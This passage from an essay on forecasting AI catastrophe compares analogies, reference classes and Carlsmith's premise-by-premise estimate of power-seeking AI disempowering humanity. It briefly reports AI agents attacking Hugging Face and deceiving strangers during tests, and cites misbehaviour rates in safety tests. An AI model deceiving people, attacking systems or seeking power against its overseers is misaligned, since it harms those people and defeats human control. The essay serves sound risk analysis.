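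One critic replied that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would fix most of the problem. The critic added that if some people give these methods too much weight, it would be better to argue about the weight. Yudkowsky, who shares Kokotajlo's complaint, predicted that people would start calling whatever they do "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo answered that this name would at least prompt someone to ask which class they used and why.

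### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten comparisons made by well-known people, including an alien species, an engineered virus and a summoned demon. Barnett thinks most such comparisons mislead because they give listeners a vivid picture of how AI will behave without any model to support it. For example, Cotra once repeated a comparison of training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. A comparison with either kind of animal can illustrate a possible outcome without showing how likely it is.

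He accepts analogies as explanations, but he accepts them as members of a reference class only if somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, whichever conclusion they favour. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* instead collects harmful cases. Most of the rates for companies, spies and invasive species come from sources that at least tried to count the harmless cases too.

Barnett wants to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. He also describes the AI systems he expects, though he says this description is not an argument. They would learn from human writing, people would select them for being helpful, and they would become part of society gradually under growing oversight. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends.

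David Manheim, commenting on the post, replied that this is no real alternative because researchers have no good theory of how language models think, and the advanced systems in dispute don't exist yet. An extrapolation without an explicit mechanism rests on intuitions about what counts as continuing a trend, so he called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". An openly stated analogy at least lets critics see what they are disputing.

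Manheim is right that forecasts about systems nobody has built need some comparison with things that exist. But Barnett's demand for evidence about AI itself has become easier to meet since 2024. AI agents have attacked Hugging Face and deceived strangers during tests, which is evidence about AI behaviour that facts about chimpanzees or dogs can't provide.

### Premises and measurements

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The best-known alternative to a reference class is to divide the argument into premises and estimate the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which focuses on systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power.

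| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |
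| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith gave a range of 0.1% to 40% in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and said he held the numbers very lightly. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Some readers suspected a multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look improbable. Six premises at 90% give 53%, and six at 70% give 12%, so a forecaster who is slightly too cautious about each step gets a much lower total. The catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that he doubted routes outside his premises made up more than about half the risk. But he may have missed routes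 nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is a general problem with advanced AI, because people can't conceive of all the relevant events.

Base rates can still inform estimates of the individual premises. Freitas-Groff points out that well-known forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which bear on the first premise, already use reference classes in some sense. The incident record bears on the fourth premise, and conquests and trading companies bear on the fifth. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise with 12.5%, the share of trading companies that came to rule large populations, would lower the total from 5% to 1.6% if his other figures stayed the same.

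Splitting the argument into premises makes such comparisons easier to defend, because each class has to resemble AI in only one respect. The story of Cortés, for example, only has to be relevant to whether an AI that sought power could succeed. However, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, and few past cases meet those conditions. For instance, no trading company had already done a trillion dollars of damage against its owners' wishes.

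Measuring AI directly avoids relying on comparisons with other kinds of agent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting milestones in AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, and measuring how people do their jobs with AI. They warn that the choice of measure matters. Over 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human-machine parity before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate-level exams, which is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

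Anyone who uses the rate of misbehaviour in safety tests to predict ordinary use is also treating the tests as a reference class. Tests are a much closer comparison than mammals or merchants, but AISI's and Anthropic's rates still differed about 1,900-fold.
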